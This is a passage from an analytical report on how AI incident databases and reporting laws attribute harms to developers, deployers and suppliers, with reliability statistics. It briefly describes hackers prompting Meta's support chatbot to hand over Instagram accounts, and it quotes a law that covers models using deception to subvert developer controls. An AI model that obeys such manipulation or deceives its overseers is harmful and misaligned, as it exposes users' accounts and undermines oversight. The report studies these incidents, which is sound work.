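| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |

No source in the voice case mentions a neural network, but the coder marks the use of one as "known" because voice-cloning software nearly always uses one. In the bankruptcy case, "fabricated content" applies to the whole motion because the firm didn't mark which errors came from AI.

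The entity code for the motion could equally be "AI" or "human". The MIT definitions put harmful output under "AI" and improper use under "human", and the letter contains admissions of both. "Other" would record the ambiguity but hide that both contributed.

Neither scheme has a place for the developer's name. Even if a coder added one, coding the motion as "OpenAI (potential)" would be wrong, because the firm's work for OpenAI doesn't make an OpenAI product the probable source.

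In the voice case, the coder should leave out "no consent check" as a potential failure. The caller may have used a commercial service, which could have asked for proof that the manager agreed to the cloning, or may have run a free model on a home computer, with no company in a position to ask. Nothing in the case makes either more likely.

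## Third view: get the evidence from those who hold it

Supporters of the third view argue that no coding rule can make up for missing evidence. Suppose two law firms send a judge identical letters of apology in which they blame unnamed "AI tools", but one firm used product A and the other used product B. A coder who has only the letters must make the same entry for both firms, whatever the coding rules. That entry will either name the wrong product for at least one firm or be incomplete for both because it names none. The firms' own records show which product each used, so supporters of this view conclude that someone should require the firms to hand over that information.

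The most useful records are the model's name, version and configuration, and logs of what people typed and what the system returned. In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, logs could show where each error came from, such as whether the wrong volume number was in the AI's answer or a person introduced it later. The configuration would show whether the tool was searching a database of real cases or writing without one.

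Often no single party holds all of this evidence. A law firm knows which product it pays for and keeps its drafts, but may not know which model wrote a particular answer. The developer can look up the model version in its logs, but may never learn that a court filing went wrong. A duty on only one of them would miss part of the evidence.

Companies also delete logs, so they should be required to keep records before anything goes wrong. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies routinely record inputs, outputs, version identifiers and settings, in a form that reveals tampering.

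### What the reporting forms require

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. The system's name and version are optional, and so are the organisations that developed or deployed it. But the person reporting the incident must state how the AI was related to it. The options include direct cause, contributing factor, human error and "other", but not "unknown".

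The form requires a description of the causal link but not the name of the system. This suits a witness who saw a self-driving car hit a fence, but not a customer who knows only that a bank refused her a loan. She could write "not known" under "other", but a researcher would then have to search the free text for such answers. The form also has a single text box for developers and deployers, so a company's name there doesn't show which role it had.

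The OECD has good reason to make so few criteria mandatory, because it wants anyone to be able to report and victims seldom know version numbers. Perset and colleagues say that those who adopt the form may make more of them mandatory.

Dixon and Frase (2025) designed the list in *AI Incidents* for mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. It covers the "AI actors" involved, the developer's system card, model card and datasheet, and all plausible contributing factors, with technical factors kept apart from others such as misuse or weak governance. Dixon and Frase accept that some facts will emerge only later, and they recommend an independent agency to investigate them. But the three documents describe a product only in general. Two customers with very different settings could attach the same model card, so an investigator would still need the configuration and logs.

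Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, use separate fields for the developer, deployer, application name, version and cause. When they compared existing databases in September 2024, neither the AIID nor the AIAAIC Repository had a standard field for the version or the cause, although the AIAAIC by then listed developers and deployers separately instead of only "operators". The schema's cause field doesn't record confidence, so a customer's guess would look the same as an engineer's finding.

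Sidhu and colleagues published the newest of these forms in July 2026. It links an initial report to follow-up and final reports, so the reporter can add facts as they emerge. The reporter can mark dates and numbers of victims as "known", "estimated" or "unknown", and can tick "unknown" for the cause. But the model's name and version are mandatory, and the reporter can't mark them as estimated or unknown. A deployer that knows only the brand must guess or leave the form incomplete, although Sidhu and colleagues say initial reports should allow for uncertainty.

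| Form | Developer and deployer | System identity | Cause | "Not yet known" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Optional, in one shared box | Name and version, optional | Link to the AI, mandatory | No option listed |
| Dixon and Frase | "AI actors" | System card, model card, datasheet | All plausible factors | No set option, but they expect later investigation |
| Agarwal and Nene | Separate fields | Name and version | Root causes or contributing factors | No option listed |
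| Sidhu and colleagues | Reporter's role and affiliation | Model name and version, mandatory | Suspected factors, mandatory | For dates, numbers and causes, but not the model |

A better form would combine Agarwal and Nene's separate fields with the "known", "estimated" and "unknown" boxes, and offer those boxes for the model too.

### The European Union's rules

*Article 73* (2024) of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or policing. The provider (the Act's term for the developer) must report such an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the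 limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, as long as a complete one follows. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An inference is therefore enough to start an inquiry, but the provider must then test it. A "potential" label in a public database doesn't oblige anyone to investigate, and it may stay there for years.

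Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the Article 73 duties apply to the deployer instead, with the necessary changes. So when a business has bought a system through a reseller and can't contact the provider, the authorities will still hear of the incident, though the deployer may be unable to tell them which model was running.

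These duties have little or no practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them, including Article 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The delay also covers the duty to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months.

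Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, has not changed. On a literal reading, the reporting duty has applied since then, but to a class of systems that the Act doesn't yet define. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty too. That reading is more sensible, because a provider can hardly owe a duty about high-risk systems before any system is legally high-risk. Even then, most systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

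Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, are also already required to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters for the quality of the evidence, because a company will write as little as it can if it expects its report to count as a confession.

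The July regulation also gives the AI Office strong powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office will receive serious incident reports under these changes. The Office can order a company to explain a system, provide access to it and retain data, and can inspect the company's premises. Of the AI-specific rules discussed here, these come closest to what supporters of the third view want. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies, but it can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

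### The American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models. Sidhu and colleagues list the events that such a developer must report:

- access to, or theft or modification of, a model's weights (its learned parameters) without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
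- a model's use of deception, outside a test, to subvert its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The statute requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't expressly require the model's version or logs. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

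New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version covered incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. Both laws target catastrophes, so a database editor would learn almost nothing from them about ordinary fraud or false citations.

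The Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is much more useful to a coder. First issued in 2021, it has required named manufacturers and operators, in the version that took effect in June 2025, to report certain crashes if an automated-driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system caused the crash. This avoids a problem with Article 73, under which the provider first has to judge whether its own product was reasonably likely to be involved.

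NHTSA publishes a record for each crash, with the company and the vehicle's make and model. The form accepts "unknown" for several facts, and companies may claim confidentiality for the software version and the written account of the crash, two of the things an outside analyst most needs.

The order also shows that compulsory reporting has its own biases. NHTSA warns that manufacturers differ in how much data their cars record and transmit. A company whose cars report crashes automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and may look less safe as a result.

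### What companies disclose without a duty to report incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues provide the best figure on self-reporting. They found 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after the event. The companies reported only 33 (1.7%) of these incidents in their filings.

Securities rules require companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, not every AI incident, so the 98% figure doesn't show that companies are ignoring a duty to report. One misleading AI-generated image, for example, is trivial for a company as large as Alphabet. The figure is still a good argument for compulsory disclosure, since it suggests that companies seldom volunteer this information to investors. Better securities disclosure wouldn't be enough, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the full dataset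 involved no company registered with the SEC.

A compulsory report can also be self-serving. A developer that has to name a cause may choose "user error", and its customer may blame the model. One remedy is to demand logs and settings and let someone else judge the cause, as aviation investigators do. The independent agency that Dixon and Frase propose could do this for AI, but it would need engineers and legal powers, and it could investigate only a small share of incidents.

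### Reports that the public can't read

Even a complete report may be useless to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Allmendinger and colleagues point out that Article 73 reports go to the authorities, not the public. An AIID editor could still have to write "Generative AI developers" even though a regulator has the product's name on file.

Defenders of confidential reporting can fairly reply that its main purpose is to prevent harm, and that a regulator can make a company fix its product without telling anyone else. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early-warning system for the authorities. Companies may also be franker in private. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the reporter's anonymity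 and the choice of who receives the reports as basic parts of the design.

But secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the regulator acted, and it removes one incentive to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. Regulators could publish the roles, product and version, and withhold the rest. This distinction matters for a law firm because its prompts may contain clients' secrets, but the name of its software usually doesn't.

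### People who won't report and records that don't exist

A reporting duty yields evidence only from people who obey it. The caller in the voice-cloning case committed fraud and won't report it. If he ran an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on his own computer, the developer has no log of the call. The only records may be on a machine that nobody can find, and he may have deleted them.

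Supporters can reply that other people may hold evidence. The victim, her bank or the phone company could report the fraud, and if someone recorded the call, a voice-cloning company could compare the recording with its own outputs. Outside reports matter even for companies that monitor their systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

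It can be hard to know which company to ask, and whether it could recognise its own output. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing outputs after they leave the system. NVIDIA's method is a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. Other companies may have similar methods that they don't publicise. But a fraudster can choose a tool without a watermark, and he may be able to switch the watermark off in a model he runs himself.

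The third view can't replace a rule for coding what remains unknown, but it can make an "unknown" entry more informative by showing why the information is missing. If the entry says "the firm declined to name the tool", a court order might help. If it says "nobody kept a log", a court order won't.

### What each regime would reveal in the two cases

The existing reporting rules would probably add nothing to either record, even if both events had happened in the EU after the high-risk rules took effect. The last two rows assume a law requiring the deployer or the victim to complete the form.

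| Regime | Bankruptcy motion | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Nothing: the list covers tools for courts, not for law firms | Nothing: voice cloning is not on the list |
| EU, general-purpose models | Nothing, unless it counted as a serious incident and the developer knew of it | The same |
| California and New York | Nothing: no death, injury or catastrophic risk | Nothing, for the same reason |
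| US road-safety order | Nothing: no vehicle | Nothing: no vehicle |
| US securities filings | Nothing from the firm, which is not registered with the SEC | Perhaps the loss, if the victim is a listed company, but not the tool |
| OECD form, if compulsory | The AI's link to the errors, and the tool only if the firm chose to name it | Intentional misuse, with the developer left blank |
| Sidhu and colleagues' form, if compulsory | Model name and version, if the firm could get them from the developer | The fraud and the loss, but not the model |

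In the bankruptcy case, the judge could ask Sullivan & Cromwell which tool its lawyers used, without any new AI law. An AIID editor could also write to the firm, though the firm has no obligation to reply. In the voice case, the best chance of identifying the tool is an ordinary criminal investigation that leads police to the caller's computer.

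## Which firms count as developer, deployer or infrastructure provider

Coding schemes define the roles differently, so even complete evidence wouldn't settle which firm goes in which field. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool under its own brand, and the tool runs on another firm's language model. An AIID editor can list both firms as developers, since Atherton and McGregor include anyone who "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology. Under the EU's AI Act, only the first company is the provider of the hiring tool, because it put the tool on the market under its own name. The same incident could therefore be attributed to the model's maker in the AIID but not in a dataset that uses the Act's definition.

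### How the definitions differ

The AIID also defines a deployer broadly, as anyone who selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used the system. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses the system "under its authority", and excludes private use. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system becomes that system's provider, and a supplier of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help it will give the provider.

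Allmendinger and colleagues take the terms "provider" and "deployer" from the Act. They add "upstream provider", which they define as the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan et al., 2025) reproduces the AIAAIC Repository's current definitions. Under these, developers include firms that commission a system or adapt a general-purpose one for a particular task. Deployers include whoever manages the system from day to day, but also "the platforms on which the system is hosted or being carried". Read literally, this includes a cloud company or app store that hosts a system but has never used it.

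The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, also coded incidents from the AI Incident Database. An early version of its taxonomy, which is still on the database's site, had a "system developer" field for the entity that created the system. Google appeared in that field in 18 incidents and Amazon, the next most frequent, in six. CSET applied a later version to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the later version defines AI harm in terms of the entity harmed, which must have experienced a harm that can be linked directly to an AI system's behaviour.

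Instead of starting from roles, Hadan and colleagues read 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository and recorded which entities were responsible for each. The table gives their counts beside the other definitions.

| Scheme | Who made the system | Who used it | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology | Selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used it | Products, platforms and infrastructure go under implicated systems |
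| EU AI Act | Develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Uses it under its authority, except privately | Article 25 covers component suppliers |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | As in the Act | As in the Act | Upstream provider of the implicated component |
| AIAAIC | Designed, developed, provided, commissioned or adapted it | Manages it day to day, or hosts or carries it | Hosting platforms count as deployers |
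| CSET | Created it (early version) | Later version separates tests by users from tests by developers | Later version starts from the entity harmed |
| Hadan and colleagues | Developer companies and partners: 67. The algorithm itself: 14 | Malicious people: 51. Adopting organisations: 38. Government bodies: 20. A user who misread the output: 1 | Dataset organisations: 9. No information: 18 |

Hadan and colleagues allowed several parties to share responsibility for an incident, so their counts for 202 incidents add up to 218. If every incident has at least one entry, at most 16 have more than one. At least 92% therefore have a single entry, although a typical AI product involves several firms. The most likely reason is that most reports focus on one culprit.

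The 14 entries for "AI algorithm" also understate developers' involvement. A company or person built each of those algorithms, most of which had given false or unexpected output. If all 14 belonged to developers whom Hadan and colleagues had not already counted, the developers' total would rise from 67 to 81, or 40% of the incidents.

"Responsible" also means more here than having contributed to the harm. Hadan and colleagues found that developer companies' incidents largely involved using people's data without informed consent, breaking the law or writing vague policies. Holding a company responsible for these is partly a judgement about what it should have done, so the 67 can't be compared directly with a count of AIID developers.

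### Who deployed Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people recover their Facebook and Instagram accounts. Hackers found they could ask it to link somebody else's Instagram account to their own email address, and then reset the password. Roth (2026), in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*, reported that Meta told the state of Maine the figure was 20,225 accounts and blamed a bug. One of the accounts had belonged to the Obama White House. The hackers used that account to post AI-generated images, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

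The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists Meta, Instagram and "hackers" as deployers in *Incident 1510*. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, as both deployer and provider. They also date the harm from 17 April, while the AIID gives 31 May and marks it as approximate.

The two records treat the hackers differently because their definitions of a deployer are worded differently. The AIID counts anyone who "intentionally used" the system, which includes the hackers, and Atherton and McGregor give attackers as an example of deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues define the deployer as the party under whose authority the system runs. Meta decided what the assistant could do and could switch it off, so the assistant remained under Meta's authority even while the hackers were giving it instructions. A coder can still record the attack in the codebook's misuse field.

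The Next Web reported that the hackers advertised stolen accounts for sale on Telegram. The codebook doesn't treat schemes run for money as private, so the Act's exclusion of private use isn't the reason the hackers are left out.

Other schemes would describe the event differently. Hadan and colleagues hold malicious people primarily responsible when outsiders bypass a system's safeguards to break in, so their entry might name the hackers and leave Meta out. The OECD's AIM record, *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), attributes the harm to a malfunction in the chatbot's "security logic", which Meta built.

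These differences affect any count by company. When Allmendinger and colleagues report results by company, they divide each incident equally among its deployers. A researcher who did the same with the AIID's labels would assign a third of the incident each to Meta, Instagram and the hackers. If the researcher counted Instagram as part of Meta, Meta's share would be two-thirds if the names were merged after dividing, or a half if they were merged before. Under the codebook, Meta gets the whole incident.

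The codebook's classification is more useful for identifying which firm could have prevented the takeovers, while the AIID's is more useful for finding attacks on chatbots. But the AIID lists both Meta and the people who exploited its software as deployers, so readers can't tell them apart from that field. A separate field for attackers would keep them searchable without listing them as deployers.

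### Hard cases for the authority test

The phrase "under its authority" fits Meta's assistant well but is harder to apply elsewhere. Suppose the caller who cloned the manager's voice used a commercial website. The website's owner ran the software and could have blocked him, just as Meta could have blocked the hackers. Yet under the codebook the caller is still the deployer, because he was running a scam for money. The best justification for treating the two cases differently is that Meta's assistant was acting for Meta, on Meta's accounts, whereas a voice-cloning site gives its customer a recording and the customer decides how to use it.

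How the codebook classifies private abuse depends on the tool used. If a student uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, the codebook records "personal use" instead of a deployer. If the student gets the same image from a social platform's public chatbot, the codebook records the platform as the deployer, because it gives platforms that role for their own AI's public answers. Under the AIID's definition, the student is a deployer in both cases. A researcher who used the codebook to count deployers would miss much of the abuse in schools unless they also counted the "personal use" entries. Hadan and colleagues found seven incidents that combined sexual deepfakes with harassment, and all of them targeted children.

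The codebook also counts people who test a product already on the market as deployers. Researchers at Stanford ran recorded interviews through speech-recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Allmendinger and colleagues list the five companies as providers and the researchers as the deployer. The researchers fit the definition because they used the software, but a reader who takes "deployer" to mean the party at fault would blame the people who discovered the problem. The many borderline cases probably help explain why the study's two language-model coders agreed less on deployers than on providers.

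Role labels can also change what a study finds. Allmendinger and colleagues report that companies had warned investors in advance about the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. If coders moved many firms from one role to the other, that gap could grow or shrink even though the companies' disclosures were the same.

### Model suppliers, hosts and platforms

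News reports usually name the product the public saw. Allmendinger and colleagues tell coders not to assume that this product is the component that failed. Coders must describe the component before naming its supplier.

The chatbot in the Instagram headlines could do harm only because Instagram's account recovery system acted on its requests. The AI Incident Database lists the two as separate implicated systems. If the recovery system should have checked the new email address and didn't, it was the component that failed. Meta owned both systems, so the coder would also enter Meta as upstream provider. If Meta had bought its identity checks from an outside vendor and those checks had failed, the coder would enter the vendor as upstream provider, even though no headline had mentioned it.

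The same reasoning applies to a legal research tool built on a general-purpose model. If the model invents a case, the model's maker is the upstream provider. If the fault lies in a database that the tool's vendor built, the vendor takes on that role too, and the model's maker has no role. The AIID's definition of a developer doesn't depend on which part failed, so an editor could list the model's maker as a developer in both cases. The failed part can be hard to identify because a provider can change an AI system without notifying the firms that deploy it, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. A tool may therefore start to fail even though the firm using it has changed nothing.

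Further down the supply chain, the definitions weren't written with every kind of firm in mind, so several entries below are literal readings:

| Firm | AIID | AIAAIC | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the underlying model | Developer | Developer | Upstream provider, if the model was the implicated component |
| Cloud host | Service listed as an implicated system, if relevant | Deployer | Upstream provider, if the hosting failed |
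| Chip maker | Chip listed as an implicated system, if relevant | No clear role | Upstream provider, if the chip failed |
| App store | Store listed as an implicated system, if relevant | Deployer | No clear role |
| Social platform that carried a deepfake | Platform listed as an implicated system | Unclear, since it carried the output and not the system | No clear role |
| Social platform whose own AI ranked the posts | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

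Atherton and McGregor classify a social platform in an influence campaign as an implicated system if it carried the material, and as a deployer only if it operated or materially implemented the relevant AI system. Under that rule, Facebook would be an implicated system if it carried a deepfake advertisement that someone else made. Google would be a deployer in a case that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, because changes to its own search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

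Many real cases involve both. One AI system made the video in the deepfake advertisement, and a second, run by Facebook, may have chosen which users saw it, helping the scam reach victims. An editor has to decide which system is "relevant" before applying the rule, but a short news story about the scam may not describe how Facebook selected the audience.

A platform can also contribute to an incident by failing to act. Hadan and colleagues list inadequate rules on AI-generated content, mainly at large media platforms, as a cause of 12 incidents (6%). A platform that leaves a fake video online has not deployed the AI that made it. In the AIID, the platform would appear only as an implicated system, so a search for companies by role could miss its owner.

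### What 53 extra incidents can show

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether leaving out upstream providers had distorted their results. Counting them added 53 incidents to the 1,901 in the main analysis of SEC-registered companies. Of those 53, 11 were added through Alphabet, 10 through Meta, seven through Amazon and six through NVIDIA. Only two of the original 1,901 moved to a different category of disclosure. The share of incidents whose type of risk the companies had never disclosed rose from 50.0% to 50.1%.

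The test answers the question about disclosure well, but it is weak evidence of how often suppliers contribute to harm, because the coders could enter a supplier only if an article or record connected it to the component, and articles seldom do. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers and deployers have little incentive to report upstream or downstream problems, since doing so could expose them to lawsuits or damage their reputation. The test would have found the same 53 additional incidents whether the true number was close to 53, because sources named the supplier every time it mattered, or over 1,000, because they named it one time in 20.

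The test also covered only companies with SEC filings in the study's data, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers, although many other firms build products on their models. It left out another 23 upstream links because the registered companies involved had no annual report from before the incident or had filings the researchers hadn't coded.

The two incidents that changed category are even weaker evidence. Adding a supplier to an incident already in the analysis changes the incident's category only if the supplier had disclosed a type of risk that the other companies hadn't. Suppliers could therefore have contributed to hundreds of the 1,901 incidents without changing the category of any of them.

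A better estimate would start with incidents where the whole supply chain is known, perhaps from court records or investigators' reports. Coders could then count how often the fault lay in a component another firm supplied. The sample would be small, and court cases aren't typical incidents, but coders would no longer mistake an unnamed supplier for one that played no part.

### Whether infrastructure needs its own role

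Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argue that several firms, linked by flows of data, often work together to produce an AI system's results. A record that lists only a developer and a deployer can leave out firms that helped to produce the harm. They also describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a firm can't see who else is in its supply chain. For example, a law firm may not know whose servers run its research tool.

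Recording these firms separately is useful because a hosting company may have the only surviving logs. One supplier's mistake can also harm the customers of many different products, and each customer will see only its own failure. If the supplier's name appeared in every record, a researcher could spot the common cause.

Existing categories don't separate these roles well. AIAAIC's definition counts hosts as deployers, so a researcher can't separate them from the firms that chose to use the system. *Appendix A* from NIST, the US standards agency, has a category of "third-party entities" for those who supply data, algorithms, models or related services to another organisation. But it also includes outside evaluators, so it doesn't distinguish the firm that built a faulty component from the one that tested it.

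If editors applied the AIID's but-for test to firms, it would count the producers of chips, servers and electricity as responsible, because a chatbot can't invent a citation without all three. A few large companies would then appear in almost every record. Their totals would mostly measure market share, and labeling them responsible wouldn't help readers distinguish one incident from another.

A narrower test would prevent most of this. The coder could ask whether the harm would still have happened if a competitor had supplied an ordinary version of the same service, and leave the firm out of the record if so. This test would exclude the company that rented out the servers behind Sullivan & Cromwell's research tool, because the program would have produced the same false citations on anyone's servers. It would include a host that mistakenly ran an outdated version of a model if the current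 version would have avoided the error.

This test would exclude many developers too, since a rival chatbot might also have invented cases. Being stricter with infrastructure is reasonable because the developer's product wrote the false citation, while the server would have run whatever program it was given. The word "ordinary" is a bigger problem because it lets some blame back into a field that is supposed to record only causes. Suppose an app store keeps selling an app that makes fake nude images after people have complained. Whether the store passes the test depends on whether an ordinary store would have removed the app, which is partly a question about how stores ought to behave.

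A separate infrastructure field seems worth having if coders fill it only when a source shows what the firm's service did in the event, and if researchers don't add its totals to those for developers and deployers. It would be empty in most records. In the voice-cloning case, a hosting company would belong in the field if it had ignored earlier reports about the same caller, but not merely because its servers ran the software.

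## How far independent coders agree

Even good definitions don't help much if coders apply them differently. Researchers check for this by having coders label the same incidents without seeing each other's answers. The degree to which their labels agree is called inter-rater reliability.

There is little evidence about how reliably coders decide which firms get a role. Of the studies below, only the one by Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement on developers and deployers, and its two main coders were AI models from the same company. The others tested labels for causes, harms or severity.

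### Cohen's kappa and the "unknown" code

The simplest measure is the share of incidents to which both coders gave the same label. It can make coders look better than they are. Two coders who write "unknown" almost every time will usually match, even if neither has read the articles. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

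A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect".

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and record whether the sources name a developer:

| | Coder B: unknown | Coder B: named |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: unknown | 85 | 5 |
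| Coder A: named | 5 | 5 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder wrote "unknown" 90 times and "named" 10 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have written "unknown" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of incidents and "named" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Now suppose both coders mark 45 incidents "unknown" and 45 "named", and again differ on 10, five each way. Each coder uses each label half the time, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80, although the coders still agree on 90% of incidents.

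The 0.44 reflects a real weakness in the coders' agreement and is not just a quirk of the formula. If each coder in the first example listed the incidents with a named developer, each list would have ten entries, and only five incidents would appear on both.

The same thing happens in real data. In *AStockArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that make investment decisions, two sets of annotations for one label matched in 94% of 1,293 cases, but kappa was only 0.48 because nearly every case received the same value. The study also reports a value of 0.94 for Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two examples above, AC1 would be 0.88 and 0.80, so the first pair of coders would score higher than the second on AC1 but lower on kappa. Unless a study publishes the counts, readers can't tell how much its result depends on the choice of measure.

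*Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) reports such results in a better way. Where relevant, it counts the matches in which both coders gave an answer such as "undetermined" or "unknown", and gives a separate agreement rate for the items to which both gave a substantive answer. An incident database could do the same for its developer field.

Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works with more than two coders or with missing labels.

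### Agreement on developers and deployers

Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code all 9,001 incidents. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, also made by Anthropic, independently coded a fixed 10% sample, or about 900. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86–0.92 for providers and 0.66–0.84 for deployers, compared with 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk.

The width of the deployer range is itself a problem. The sample was the same each time, so the models most likely changed their answers between runs. A researcher who ran the comparison once could have reported anything from barely "substantial" to "almost perfect" agreement. The MIT AI Risk Repository measured this inconsistency in its June 2026 pilot by running each of eight models three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, with an average self-consistency of 94%, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

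The published kappas also don't separate matches on "unknown" from matches on a company's name. This matters because many incidents in the dataset have no named actor. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use (45%).

When coders enter a company's name instead of just "named", frequent use of "unknown" can inflate kappa. Suppose two coders both write "unknown" for 45 of 100 incidents and both name a company in the other 55, but name the same company in only 35 of those. They agree on 80 incidents. If the names are spread thinly over many companies, chance agreement comes almost entirely from "unknown" and is about 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20. Kappa is then about 0.75, which counts as "substantial", even though the coders chose the same company in only 64% of the incidents where they named one.

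Allmendinger and colleagues also compared Opus with a human coder on 100 incidents and obtained a kappa of 0.92. This is reassuring about the coding as a whole, but it combines all four labels, so agreement on actor roles could be much lower. If 0.92 were a simple average and the other three labels had each scored 0.97, the kappa for actor roles would be 0.77. A separate human comparison for providers and deployers would show how well the coders agree on roles, and the data presumably already exist.

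The researchers resolved the two models' disagreements by hand, but about 90% of incidents had no second coder. Errors that a second coder would have exposed probably remain in that part of the dataset.

### Agreement on causes and severity

Human coders have agreed less on causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 before discussing their answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes (the technical or organisational reasons for the harm). Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking harm that might have occurred but that reports couldn't confirm.

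Under Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding about failure modes as provisional. Their caution is justified because one of the few boundaries on which coders agreed least separates the largest failure mode, "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), from one of the next largest, "governance noncompliance" (227 incidents). If coders moved 86 incidents from the first category to the second, the second would be larger.

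Agreement is difficult partly because coders give each incident only one failure mode, the one closest to the harm. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure and noted that nobody had checked the alert before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably decide that the missing check was closer to the harm and choose inadequate oversight. Their labels would count as a disagreement even though both coders understood the event the same way.

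Jiao and colleagues didn't code who provided or deployed the systems, so they had to base their proposals for dividing responsibility between developers and deployers on other literature. They recommend adding both roles to future datasets.

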